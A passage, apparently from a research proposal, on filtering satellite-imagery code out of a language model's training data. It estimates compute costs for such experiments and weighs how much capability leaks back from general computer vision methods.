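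Removing the code would be difficult. General vision libraries contain functions written for overhead images, such as those for rotated boxes, and deleting a whole library would also remove much of the general vision code. The researchers would have to cut individual functions and then search the remaining text for fragments that explain them.

The cost depends on how capable the model has to be. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Training a similar one takes about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, or roughly 16,000 hours on one H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $40,000, and three runs of each version would cost about $360,000. But a model of that size might be unable to write a working detector even if it were trained on all the data. A model with ten times the parameters,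 trained on ten times the text, would cost about $4 million per run. A government institute or an AI company could probably afford that, but most universities probably couldn't.

The isolated version may also exaggerate the leakage rate. Satellite researchers need general vision methods even when they have full access to their own field, so removing those methods takes away basic tools as well as a possible substitute for the restricted research. Removing the neighbouring fields one at a time would help show which ones the model relies on. A government could use the same results to decide whether extending its rule is practical. It might restrict one more small field if most of the recovery comes from there, but if most comes from general computer vision, it would have to restrict the methods behind medical scanners and self-driving cars to keep a rule about satellite photographs effective.
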